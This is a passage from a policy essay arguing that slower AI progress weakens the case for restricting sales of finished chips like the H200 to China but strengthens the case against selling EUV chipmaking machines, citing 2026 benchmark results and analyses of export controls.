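Results later in 2026 made the claim of a plateau out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve completely, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a comparable test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such results leave little reason to base policy on the belief that progress has stopped, though they don't prove that superintelligence is near or that companies can reach it just by using more chips.

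The conditional argument still holds, because progress could slow down, but it would also have to account for how easily China can catch up. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kritik Bakış's reprint of an essay by former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, treats this as a separate question from whether superintelligence is possible. Even without superintelligence, the United States and China could face a long contest in which breakthroughs are hard to copy and computing power remains an advantage. But if China developed its own complete supply of good chips, Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would become essentially useless, even with superintelligence within reach.

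*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and finds little evidence that a gap in chip performance would last. But it also cites forecasts that Huawei's production will fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5.3% in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. China could obtain a technology without being able to manufacture it in large quantities, and a gap that takes 20 years to close may still decide the outcome of events in the first ten.

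The risk that controls backfire also grows over a longer period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theory model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones are too easy to evade. A new Chinese toolmaker that needs ten years to succeed would hardly matter if transformative AI is five years away, but if it is 20 years away, the toolmaker could supply Chinese fabs for a decade before then.

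Brookings' argument therefore applies better to finished chips than to chipmaking machines. A chip that Nvidia sells to China in 2027 will be obsolete by the mid-2030s, so if transformative AI is far off, the sale will do little to reduce the United States' future lead. The gain from selling is also small while the Chinese government limits purchases. Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to late October equalled only about 2.5% of its total revenue in the quarter before. An EUV machine, by contrast, could produce chips for decades, and Chinese engineers could learn from it how to use the next one. Expecting slower AI progress is a reason to worry less about selling H200s but more about selling EUV machines, because China would have longer to benefit from the machines.
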